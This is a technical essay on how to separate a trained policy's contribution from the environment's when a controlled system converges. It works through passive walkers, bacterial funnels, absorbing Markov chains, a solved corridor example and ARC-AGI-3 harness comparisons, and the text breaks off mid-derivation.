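# Separating a policy's contribution from the environment's in closed-loop convergence

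## How an environment can bring about convergence by itself

Closed-loop convergence is the tendency of a system under repeated control to end in the same few states from many starting points. A room with a thermostat ends near one temperature, and a robot arm controlled by a neural network ends with its gripper around the cup. Many systems settle into a small set of states under a poor controller, or under none at all, so observers may be wrong to credit the controller, as they usually do. A list of successful runs looks the same whether or not the controller caused the convergence. Anyone who evaluates a controller therefore needs a way to tell how much of the outcome came from the controller and how much from the environment.

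Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives some representation of its environment's state at each time step, selects an action, and finds itself in a new state one step later. The course notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* state that this new state arises only "in part" from the agent's action. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and today it is usually a trained network. The *environment* is everything outside a boundary that the investigator has to declare, including the rule by which each state follows from the previous state and action. The two form a *closed loop* when actions change the state and the changed state affects later actions.

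The *target set* is the small set of states in which the system tends to end up, whether or not anyone intended it to. Its *basin* is the set of starting states from which the system gets there. The corresponding term in control engineering is region of attraction, which *New Dynamic Behavior* defines for a single equilibrium point as all the initial conditions that converge to it. An *absorbing state* is one that the system cannot leave.

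### A definition that a ball in a valley satisfies

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small target set from any state in a larger basin, and that keeps evolving toward that set despite perturbations along the way.

Several familiar systems fail this test. Billiard balls in motion always come to rest, but moving one a few inches while they are still rolling changes their final arrangement. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one. Water in a capped bottle stays in the bottle without converging to it, because a molecule outside would not move back in, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

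A ball in a valley meets every clause of the definition, although the system contains no controller, sensor or policy. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target set is the bottom. If someone shifts the ball or changes its speed while it rolls, it still reaches the bottom. A ball that starts outside the valley rolls somewhere else or does not roll, and a cube in place of the ball would stay where it was put down. The lack of a controller is consistent with Flint's view, because he considers the system as a whole and does not look for a separate part that does the optimizing.

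In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail notes that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted, and that most attempts would count any system with an attractor (a set of states that the system tends toward from nearby states). Dovetail calls this "boring optimization" and accepts that attractors represent optimizers, but considers agents the more interesting class. Showing that a system converges robustly therefore leaves open whether the policy or the environment made it converge, which matters to anyone who wants to credit the policy.

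### Energy loss under gravity

Gravity alone would not bring a ball in a bowl to rest. Without friction, the ball would roll through the bottom, climb the far side and come back, indefinitely. Friction drains its energy until the bottom is the only place it can be, wherever it started.

Almádi, Dawson and Domokos (2025) describe a more surprising example in *Building a monostable tetrahedron*. A tetrahedron of uniform density always has at least two faces on which it can rest. They built one with a single stable face by weighting a frame of thin carbon-fiber tubes with a core of tungsten carbide, which is denser than lead. Placed on any other face, it tips over until it lies on the stable one, which takes one fall from two of the faces and two falls from the third. Nothing in it senses its orientation. It was hard to build because even the pattern of falls with the largest tolerance required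 the center of mass to lie within a 1.4-cubic-centimeter region of a 669-cubic-centimeter solid. After three lunar landers tipped over, the builders hope that similar geometry could help spacecraft right themselves on level ground.

The tetrahedron ends up motionless, but energy loss can also stabilize a motion, which looks much more like the work of a controller. In *Passive Dynamic Walking*, McGeer (1990) studied a machine that was essentially two stiff legs with curved feet and a pin joint at the hip. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp with a 2.5 percent slope, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait at 0.46 meters per second. Gravity and inertia generated the whole stepping pattern, whereas other two-legged machines of the time needed continuous feedback or a precalculated schedule of joint torques with small corrections.

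The machine had small motors, but they did not generate the gait. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1988), an earlier report on the same work, explains that they retracted the swinging foot just far enough to clear the ground, which walking toys do by rocking from side to side. Coleman and Ruina later built a two-legged toy with no control system, described in *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (1997). It walks stably downhill powered only by gravity, although it falls over in every standing position.

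To explain why such a gait settles, McGeer used a wagon wheel without its rim, rolling downhill on the ends of its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the impact multiplies the wheel's speed by some factor η smaller than one. Between impacts the slope adds a fixed amount, c, to the square of the speed. If v is the speed just after one impact and v′ the speed just after the next, then

v′² = η²(v² + c).

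The speed repeats from step to step when it equals a particular value v\*, with v\*² = η²c/(1 − η²). Subtracting this from the first equation gives

v′² − v\*² = η²(v² − v\*²),

so any excess or shortfall in the squared speed shrinks by the factor η² at every step. A wheel that rolls too fast loses more in each impact than the slope gives back, and a wheel that rolls too slowly loses less. In one worked example in the 1988 report η is 0.90, which means that about a fifth of the error disappears with each step.

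The two-legged machine behaves similarly, but with three kinds of error instead of one. On the 2.5 percent slope, an error in walking speed shrinks to 70 percent of its size at each step, and an error in the swing of the free leg shrinks to about 5 percent. A mismatch between step length and speed shrinks more slowly, to 83 percent, and changes sign at each step. An engineer would otherwise write such corrections into a feedback law, but here they happen without the machine ever measuring its own speed. The target set is a repeating cycle of states. Unlike a satellite in orbit, the machine returns to its cycle after a nudge.

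The basin of attraction for a passive walker's gait is narrow in places. If someone stands the legs upright and lets go, the machine falls over. McGeer calculated that many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few percent in the starting speed of the supporting leg, though the speed of the swinging leg can vary widely. The edge of the basin is sharp, and a machine that starts barely inside it still settles into the gait. In midstride, a machine can typically survive a horizontal shove at the hip of up to about a quarter of the impulse that would topple it if it stood with its legs locked. McGeer wrote that anything stronger would call for active control.

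### Passages that funnel many paths into one

The ball and the walker need no actions at all. A funnel needs something that moves, although the movement can be aimless.

In *A Wall of Funnels Concentrates Swimming Bacteria*, Galajda, Keymer and colleagues (2007) etched a chamber 400 micrometers square into a silicon chip and divided it with a row of 13 funnels, each ending in a gap less than 4 micrometers wide. They filled both halves evenly with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that swims in straight runs and changes direction randomly between them. Within about an hour, the half on the narrow side of the funnels held three times as many bacteria as the other half.

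A bacterium that runs into a wall tends to follow it. On the wide side of the funnels, the slanting walls lead many bacteria to a gap, while on the narrow side the walls lead them away from it, so crossing is easier from the wide side. Bacteria therefore accumulate on the narrow side until equal numbers cross each way. The ratio of the two densities then equals the ratio of the two crossing rates. A rough estimate from the geometry predicted a ratio of 5. The team suggested that fabrication had rounded the edges of the funnels, which would make the return trip easier than in the original design.

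Bacteria can also steer by chemical signals and sometimes move toward one another, so the team had to rule out that the swimmers had gathered by themselves. A strain without a working chemical-sensing network concentrated just as much. No imbalance developed when the wall was flat, with evenly spaced openings and no funnels. In a longer device with seven funnel walls in series, the swimmers' density rose exponentially from one end to the other, while non-swimming bacteria stayed evenly spread.

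The bacteria supplied the movement and the environment supplied its direction, and the effect required both. The effect vanishes entirely in non-swimmers, so someone who made only that comparison might credit all of it to the bacteria, while someone who compared only the two walls might credit all of it to the environment. The strain without chemical sensing is the most informative control because it still moves but lacks one way of choosing where to go.

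The same principle works in open liquid. In *Deployable micro-traps to sequester motile bacteria*, Di Giacomo, Krödel and colleagues (2017) printed microscopic egg-shaped traps with funnel openings and put 300 of them into a drop of bacterial suspension. The insides of the traps made up 5 percent of the drop's volume. After three hours the surrounding liquid held 60 percent fewer bacteria than an untreated sample, and after nine hours about 70 percent fewer. The depletion had nearly leveled off by three hours because the funnels make bacteria more likely to swim in than out but do not stop them from leaving.

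### Absorbing states that collect whatever wanders in

If a system always has some chance of reaching a state it can't leave, it will eventually end up in one, even if that chance is small. The standard example, from LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, is a drunkard on a street with five corners, numbered from 0 (home) to 4 (a bar). From any corner in between, the drunkard walks one block left or right with equal probability, and stays put after reaching home or the bar. The walk is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state and on chance.

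The drunkard is certain to end up at one of the two ends. Every corner in between has some route to an end, so we can choose a number of steps m and a probability p less than one such that, from any corner, the chance of not having arrived within m steps is at most p. After 2m steps that chance is at most p², and after 3m steps at most p³, so it approaches zero. On this street the chance of not having arrived halves every two steps, and after twenty steps it is less than one in a thousand. The argument does not depend on where the drunkard wants to go. It holds for any chain in which every state has some path to an absorbing state, however unlikely that path is.

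The drunkard is certain to end at home or the bar, but the probability of each depends on the starting corner. The walk ends at home with probability 3/4 from corner 1, 1/2 from corner 2 and 1/4 from corner 3. If a passer-by moves the drunkard from corner 1 to corner 3, the walk still ends at one of the two places, but the probability that it ends at home falls to 1/4. Home and the bar together therefore behave as a target set in Flint's sense, but home alone does not. A trained policy's high rate of finishing is poor evidence of the policy's contribution when the system would finish under any rule of movement. The evidence has to come from which absorbing state the system reaches and how that depends on the policy.

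### The corridor

A small artificial example combines a slope with absorbing states and can be solved exactly. A walker starts in cell 5 of a row of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Cell 10 is the target and cell 0 is a trap. Both are absorbing, so a run ends when the walker reaches either.

At each step the policy observes the walker's cell and picks left, right or stay. With probability 0.2 the slope moves the walker one cell toward the target regardless of the policy's choice. Otherwise, the chosen action takes effect. The trained policy picks "right" in every cell. It receives the new cell after each step, as a closed loop requires, but would act the same without this feedback.

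Suppose someone watches the walker reach cell 10 and wants to know what the training achieved. They have to decide what counts as the policy. The rule "always go right" does, but the slope could arguably be part of it too if the same engineer designed both, much as McGeer chose the curve of his walker's feet. They also have to choose what the walker would do without the policy, such as stay put, step at random or follow a simpler rule. They then have to decide how much of the credit for reaching cell 10 should go to the policy, since the slope was pushing the same way.

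## Deciding what counts as the policy and what as the environment

An investigator could assign many parts of real systems to either the policy or the environment, just as they could the corridor's slope. A more basic objection to sorting them is that some systems may have no line dividing the two.

### Whether optimization has a location

*The ground of optimization* treats the whole system as the thing that optimizes, and Flint argues that the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer. One example is a tree in a sealed plot of soil and air. The plot tends toward containing a full-grown tree whether it starts with a seed, a sapling or a stump. The tree's DNA is a poor candidate for the part responsible, even though the tree's growth depends on it and it stays the same throughout the tree's life. Every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and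 DNA makes nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it does not operate inside the plot.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used another example to challenge an earlier definition of optimization. He asked whether the liver is an optimizer of income, since a person whose liver stops working can't earn money. Flint thinks the question rests on a mistake. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car. The pump is necessary for the car to move, but so are many other parts.

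Filan replied that a liver clearly does optimize, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep conditions in the body steady, but that it doesn't optimize its owner's income. On this view, the question can have an answer once someone names the target. Similarly, a robot's joint controllers, which hold each joint at the commanded angle, optimize joint angles but may contribute nothing to the choice of where the robot goes.

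Flint thinks systems differ in how well an observer can tell the engine of optimization from its object, and he calls this *duality*. A robot that moves a vase is a highly dual system. It still works if someone shifts the vase or rearranges the room, but cutting a wire or changing one bit of critical code can stop it. This contrast between a sturdy object and a fragile engine, which a tree lacks, lets an observer tell the two apart.

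The robot is also easy to retarget, because changing a few memory cells makes it take the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all of its cells. A trained network running on a robot is both dual and retargetable, so even someone who accepts Flint's view of trees can reasonably try to divide that system into policy and environment.

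John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that fragility is the wrong sign to look for. A well-built AI would keep working after a server failed or a disk lost data, and ideally after small bugs appeared in its own code, so it would fail the duality test despite being the engine. Flint agreed, and attributed the fragility of current AI systems to their reliance on hardware that is mostly undisturbed by its surroundings. Fragility is therefore some evidence that a part is the engine, but sturdiness is not evidence against it.

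### Adding a part, or changing a region

Rohin Shah suggested a way to single out one part of a system while keeping Flint's definition. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for the task's target set. How well it solves the task depends on how quickly the system reaches the target set and how much disturbance the system withstands.

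Shah noticed that this addition test is too permissive. An accounting program and its user together tend toward correct accounts, so the program passes, even though the user may be mostly responsible for that result. Shah suggested also requiring that the combined system withstand changes in the user's behavior. Flint also pointed out that someone who gives the vase robot new coordinates is, strictly speaking, adding a different object for each target.

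The corridor shows how much the test depends on what the environment does alone. Suppose the walker stays put without a policy unless the slope moves it. Nothing moves it left, so from cell 5 it is certain to reach cell 10. The corridor is then already an optimizing system for cell 10, so the trained policy cannot turn it into one. The policy only gets the walker there faster, in 5 steps instead of the 25 that the slope alone takes on average.

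Dovetail's wiki page *Optimizer* proposes a test that changes a part instead of adding one. If two states of the world differ only within one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the optimization can be attributed to that region.

According to the page, testing regions separately can also mislead, because some effects depend on several regions together. For example, a heater might be wired to two switches, like a light on a staircase. When the heater is off, flipping either switch turns it on, so each switch has an effect when tested alone. Flipping both leaves the heater off, which suggests that the pair contributes nothing. This makes it harder to divide credit among parts.

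Filan's liver passes both tests. Two people who differ only in whether their liver works will differ in whether they earn money, and giving a liver to someone who lacks only that restores a system that tends toward a fuller bank account. Neither test distinguishes a part that steers the system from one that is merely necessary. It helps to ask how much the rest of the system can change before the part stops working. A liver needs an almost complete human body around it, while a good vase robot works in many rooms. *Optimizer* suggests measuring an optimizer's robustness this way, and Shah similarly measures an object's generality by the number and variety of tasks it can solve.

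### Whether a room controls its thermostat

A feedback loop raises a different difficulty. People say that a thermostat controls a room, but Wentworth has observed that one can equally describe the room as optimizing the thermostat. A simple model shows why. Let T be the room's temperature, O the temperature outdoors, s the setting on the dial and H the heater's output, which the thermostat adjusts gradually. With positive constants k and c,

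rate of change of T = H − k(T − O),

rate of change of H = c(s − T).

The room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the outdoors, and the thermostat raises the heater's output whenever the room is too cold. The room temperature T settles at the setpoint s, and the heater output H settles at k(s − O), where O is the outdoor temperature and k is the rate of heat loss per degree of difference. Each quantity corrects errors in the other. If someone opens a window for a minute, the heater brings the temperature back. If someone turns the heater up by hand, the room becomes too warm, which brings the output back down.

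While the weather stays the same, nothing in this behavior shows which half of the loop is the controller. On a cold night, the heater settles at a different output but the room still ends at temperature s, which shows that the heater is regulating the room's temperature by varying its output. An investigator can often find the regulated quantity by changing outside conditions and looking for what stays the same.

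Another option is to reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that store a model of the world and a goal, and search for actions that serve the goal. This definition excludes the room and the thermostat, but it would also exclude many trained policies, which may map observations straight to actions without searching. We would still not know what those policies contribute.

### Disturbance and correction

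The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought of goal-directed systems as ones that reach the same end from various starting points and despite disturbances. A ball in a bowl fits that description. To exclude it, Nagel also required the disturbance and the correction to be independent variables, meaning that any value of one must be compatible with any value of the other, apart from the mechanism that links them.

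A heated room meets this requirement, because if someone disconnects the thermostat, the heater can be on or off at any temperature. The ball in the bowl doesn't meet it, because the shape of the bowl fixes the force that pulls the ball back at every point. McGeer's walking machine also fails, because moving faster automatically makes it lose more energy at each impact.

The corridor's policy meets Nagel's requirement, since any action could be assigned to any cell. But a policy that chooses "right" in every cell doesn't correct for anything, because its choice never depends on where the walker is. The requirement can rule out a ball in a bowl, but meeting it doesn't show that a policy responds to disturbances.

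The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue that anything goal-directed is guided by an external field larger than itself. A bacterium swimming toward food can get back on course after a disturbance because the chemical gradient is still there at its new position. On this account, much of the persistence that observers credit to the bacterium comes from its surroundings.

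McShea and Babcock's focus on the external field is a useful corrective for trained policies, which also depend on outside cues and may fail in a room without them. But a bacterium that cannot sense chemicals gets no guidance from a chemical gradient, so the account also needs something in the bacterium that responds to the field. Nagel concentrated on this internal response, and a closed loop needs both it and the field.

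### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, complain that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They argue that retargeting doesn't identify the agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes its outcomes. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

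The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70 percent of the time if it chooses right and 30 percent if it chooses left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, it will switch to choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly may block the water as well as a valve, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

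Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure by representing the rule behind each variable as a variable of its own. They change these rules one at a time and see which others change. They identify the mouse's choice as a decision because its rule responds to where the cheese is likely to be, but would stop responding if the choice no longer affected anything.

The procedure provably sorts variables into decisions, goals and chance events correctly under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally and that an experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule. The proof also takes the list of variables as given, and what the procedure identifies as an agent's decisions depends on that list. If the list omits a real decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions.

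*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a sharper example of this dependence. In a case with the same causal structure as the mouse's, the procedure identifies an agent only if the model includes the extra variables for rules, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that doesn't need these variables.

Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy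 no longer changes.

For example, suppose someone reverses the corridor's controls, so that choosing "right" moves the walker left and vice versa. The trained policy would still choose "right", and the walker would end in the trap in 1,024 runs out of 1,025. Training in the reversed corridor would produce a policy that chooses "left". An investigator who wants to credit something with *aiming* at cell 10 therefore has a good reason to include the training process, but one who wants to know what the finished policy does for the walker can leave it out.

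### Frames that an observer has to choose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior choice.

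The boundary around a person holding a stick may include or exclude the stick, depending on what the person is doing. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the model contains, a point from work by Kenton's group. Goals are even easier to attribute, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its aim. A policy that always gives the same action for the same observation is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

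Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. They make a good case that verdicts depend on such choices, but they also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. Some frames may suit a given purpose much better than others, and they themselves mention predictive usefulness as one possible way to select a frame.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the division between agent and environment also affects the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before the network receives it. An analyst can count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. The network receives the same pixels either way, and many learning algorithms behave identically. But the optimal value function, which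 gives the best future reward an agent can expect from each state and action, generally differs between the two choices.

In an example from Jiang, a learner has only one available action and cannot distinguish two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 if the analyst treats the situations as one state with a random reward, but only −0.5 if the analyst treats them as two states, even though no reward is negative and the learner cannot choose wrongly.

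In Jiang's example, the analyst moves the boundary between policy and environment only in the analysis, which changes what can be proved but not what happens. When someone runs an experiment to compare two policies, the boundary also determines which parts they replace, so moving it can change what happens in the experiment.

### The layers of a trained system

Several layers usually separate a network's learned weights from the world they act on, and many of these layers can help a system converge even if the weights are poor. The table lists the layers from the outside in.

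| Layer | What it does | How it can help without good weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Sets the slopes, walls and obstacles | A slope or funnel carries the system toward the target set |
| Reset rules | Decide where each run starts and when it ends | Every run can start inside the basin |
| Body | Sets the masses, joints and shape of the machine | Passive legs can settle into a steady gait |
| Hand-built low-level controller | Turns commands such as joint angles into motor forces | It holds a posture even if the command never changes |
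| Action filters or scaffolding | Block or replace commands; with a language model, also manage memory and tools | A filter can remove the actions that lead to failure |
| Network architecture | Limits which rules the network can represent | Its structure can favor useful behavior, as experiments with untrained weights can reveal |
| Learned weights | Store what training changed | |

The slope in the corridor is terrain. If it counts as environment, the trained policy saves 20 steps on average compared with a walker that stays put. But if one engineer designed both the slope and the rule, the investigator might count both as the policy. Removing the policy would then leave a flat corridor in which the walker never moves, so every arrival at cell 10 would be due to the policy. The walker behaves the same in both cases, which differ only in where the investigator draws the boundary between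 policy and environment.

An action filter can have an even larger effect. Suppose a badly trained network chooses "left" in every cell, and a safety filter replaces every "left" with "stay". With the filter, the slope takes the walker to cell 10 every time, so the network appears to succeed. Without it, the network reaches cell 10 in 1 run out of 1,025. An investigator who counts the filter as environment will find that the worst possible network does as well as the best one, except in speed, while one who counts it as policy will find that the filter and network together do far better than the network alone.

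The reset rule matters too. If each run started in cell 9 instead of cell 5, the same bad network would reach the target about a quarter of the time without any filter, even though its choices would be no better.

The low-level controller is easy to overlook in robotics. Many learned policies output a desired angle for each joint, and a conventional feedback controller computes the forces. If that controller counts as environment, a network that always outputs the same standing posture may keep a robot upright through small shoves. If it counts as policy, and the comparison removes it along with the network, the robot collapses. Someone who reports that "the policy keeps the robot standing" needs to say which comparison they mean.

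### One model with two scores

This question now comes up publicly with language models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The model and the game form a closed loop. The software that connects them, usually called a harness, determines, among other things, what the model can remember from earlier turns.

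ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensing long histories.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent on November 17, 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) says that the Astra version of that model reached this score only with a provider adapter. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

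ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives more detailed figures for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Raising reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased the model's score from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, but only from 98.0 to 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. How much extra reasoning helps therefore has no single answer unless the harness is specified.

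Commentators have drawn the line in opposite places. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, credits GPT-6 Astra's best score, 99.9 percent, to the software around it. OpenAI had already blamed the harness for the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

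Neither the model nor the harness can be given all the credit. Changing only the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score by about 36 points at the highest reasoning effort. Changing the model also had a large effect: GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on ARC Prize's official harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard one. Better memory alone did not solve the games, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent with it, although the public games are harder than the ones used for the official scores.

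The memory in these harnesses also matters for Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, as the corridor policy's do after training, but a model that remembers what its earlier moves did can find out how the controls work and adapt its play within a single run. How well it adapts depends partly on that memory, which one investigator would assign to the policy and another to the environment.

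ARC Prize handles the disagreement by reporting and labeling the two harnesses' scores separately. The standard score shows how models compare when they all get the same simple interface, while the adapter score shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

### A rule for declaring the boundary

Before running any comparison, an investigator should draw the boundary around exactly what the comparison will replace. This means listing the observations the policy receives and the actions it outputs, then assigning every layer to one side. Replacing the trained policy with another then changes everything on the policy side and leaves the environment side, including the reset rules and any filters, the same.

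The line between policy and environment should depend on what the investigator wants to know. An investigator who wants to know what training achieved should count only the learned weights as the policy, because training changed nothing else. A factory choosing between two complete robots should also include the body and the low-level controller, since it will buy them together. If a layer could reasonably go on either side and the choice affects the conclusion, the investigator should run the comparison both ways and report both results.

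In the corridor, the policy is the table that assigns left, right or stay to each cell from 1 to 9, so the action it chooses depends only on the walker's current cell. The environment includes the slope, the two absorbing ends, the start in cell 5 and the 0.2 chance that the slope overrides the action. These stay the same whichever policy replaces the trained one.

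## Choosing a policy to compare with

Once an investigator has declared the boundary, the basic comparison is easy to describe. Keep the environment, the starting states and the time allowed, replace the trained policy with another one, and compare how often each reaches the target set. If π is the trained policy, π₀ the comparison policy and T the number of steps allowed, the effect of the swap is

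Δ = P(reach the target within T steps, using π) − P(reach the target within T steps, using π₀).

Both probabilities are averages over the same starting states. If the system can leave the target set after reaching it, the investigator also has to decide whether reaching it is enough or the system must still be there at the end.

Choosing π₀ is the hard part. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a way to measure optimization in bits. It assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which can be either what happens if nobody acts or what happens after some default action. A commenter replied that finding this default is "the entire problem, basically". For example, getting a taco should take less optimization in Berkeley than in a desert, because tacos are easier to get there, but we can't measure either amount without first knowing the default probability of getting one in each place.

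### Comparisons that take away the policy's choices

Taking *no action* removes everything the policy does and leaves the passive dynamics, plus any filters and low-level controllers counted as part of the environment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every environment has a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. That is reasonable in a grid world, but a robot's policy outputs a list of numbers, and zero may mean no torque, no velocity or a joint angle of zero degrees. A drone that takes velocity commands hovers when they are zero, because its flight controller keeps adjusting the rotors. If the policy sets the thrust of each rotor directly, zeros make the same drone fall.

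A *constant action* doesn't depend on observations or time, but it can still affect where the system goes. Holding a standing posture is a constant action, and so is turning a car's steering wheel fully to the left. An investigator who happens to pick a harmful constant will credit the trained policy for merely avoiding that harm. It's safer to try many constants and report the best.

*Uniformly random actions* keep the system moving but don't depend on what the policy observes, as with the bacteria that could swim but not sense chemicals. They can explore well enough to find the exit of a small maze, which no constant action would reach, but on a highway random steering is worse than holding the wheel still. The result also depends on how long each random action lasts. If a robot's motor commands change at random many times a second, they may largely cancel out and leave it trembling in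 place, while the same commands held for a second each could carry it across the room.

An *untrained network* with the same architecture and input and output processing as the trained one differs from it only in its weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of training. Its only randomness is in the initial weights, so unlike a random policy, it always responds to the same observation in the same way. A single untrained network may do unusually well or badly by chance, so the comparison needs many of them.

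Comparing the policy with an *earlier checkpoint*, a copy of its weights saved partway through training, measures only the effect of the training after that point. This helps show when a skill appeared, but it is a poor measure of the policy's whole contribution because the checkpoint may already have learned most of the task.

### Comparisons that keep some control

A *fixed schedule* can be a capable controller. It keeps timing and coordination and removes only the policy's response to observations. For legged robots, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, give each joint i a desired position that follows a wave,

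desired position at time t = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

The constants a, φ and b set the wave's size, timing and center for that joint. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, which roughly separates swinging a leg from standing on it. A search algorithm tunes these constants to maximize the total reward of a run. The formula uses no measurements of the robot, so a computer can calculate the whole sequence before the robot moves.

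The robot's low-level controller still uses feedback to follow these positions, so testing whether the task needs any feedback would require replacing that controller too.

The *best member of a restricted controller family* generalizes this idea. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, uses it on simulated soft robots, whose bodies are grids of small blocks, some of which lengthen and shorten on command. For a body B, a family of controllers C, an environment E, a task T and a search budget Q, Zhang defines

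S(B; C, E, T, Q) = the highest expected reward that a search with budget Q finds among the controllers in C.

Zhang tries several families of controllers. In the simplest, every block holds a constant length. In another, all the active blocks pulse together. The main family sends a wave through the body and has four adjustable numbers, whatever the body's size. It includes the pulsing controllers as a special case, so with enough search it does at least as well as they do.

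The choice of family can reverse a conclusion. Two of Zhang's walking robots earn almost the same reward with their trained policies, 10.58 and 10.60. If the wave's timing depends on each block's position in the body, the best simple controllers score 5.93 on one robot and 2.12 on the other. If the timing depends on the order in which the software numbers the blocks, the scores are 1.66 and 2.06, so the second robot now has the higher score. Numbering is a less natural basis for a wave than position, but removing the vertical part of the position-based wave also changed the rankings on the walking task considerably. Zhang therefore recommends reporting results for several families and defining each one.

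The search budget matters because a poor search makes the environment look less helpful than it is. Zhang tested this by doubling the budget from 48 trials to 96, which raised the median robot's score by 2.4 to 4.9 percent of the score range, depending on the task. A skeptic could still ask for a larger family of controllers, since the result only shows how much success is available to the controllers that were declared and searched.

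### Solving the corridor

We can calculate the result of each comparison in the corridor. Suppose the comparison policy picks left or right with equal probability at every step. The slope moves the walker right with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 splits evenly between the two actions. The walker therefore moves right with probability p = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and left with probability q = 0.4.

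This is the same problem as a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each bet and stops at zero dollars or at N dollars. The solution in Columbia University's *Gambler’s Ruin Problem* starts by considering the first step. If Pᵢ is the probability of reaching the target from cell i, then

Pᵢ = pPᵢ₊₁ + qPᵢ₋₁.

Because p + q = 1, we can rearrange this as

Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ = (q/p)(Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁).

So each increase in probability from one cell to the next is r = q/p times the increase before it. The probability is 0 at the trap, so the first increase is P₁, and adding up the first i increases gives

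Pᵢ = P₁(1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹) = P₁(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r).

The probability at the target, cell N, is 1. This determines P₁, and substituting it gives

Pᵢ = (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ).

If r = 1, all the increases are equal and Pᵢ is i/N. For a walker that starts halfway, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + rⁱ). With r = 2/3 and i = 5, this is 243/275, or 88.4 percent. A policy that always chooses left has p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, so r = 4, which gives the earlier figure of 1 run in 1,025. On a flat corridor, the random policy has r = 1 and succeeds half the time.

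Many policies choose different actions in different cells, and many environments are not a single row. For these, LibreTexts gives a general method that works for any absorbing Markov chain. Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving from each non-absorbing state to each other non-absorbing state in one step, and let R be the table of probabilities of moving from each non-absorbing state to each absorbing one. The entries of Qᵏ are then the probabilities of being in each non-absorbing state after k steps. Summing over all k gives the expected number of visits to each state,

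I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. To end in a particular absorbing state, the system must visit some non-absorbing state and step from there into the absorbing one. Multiplying expected visits by the probabilities of that last step gives

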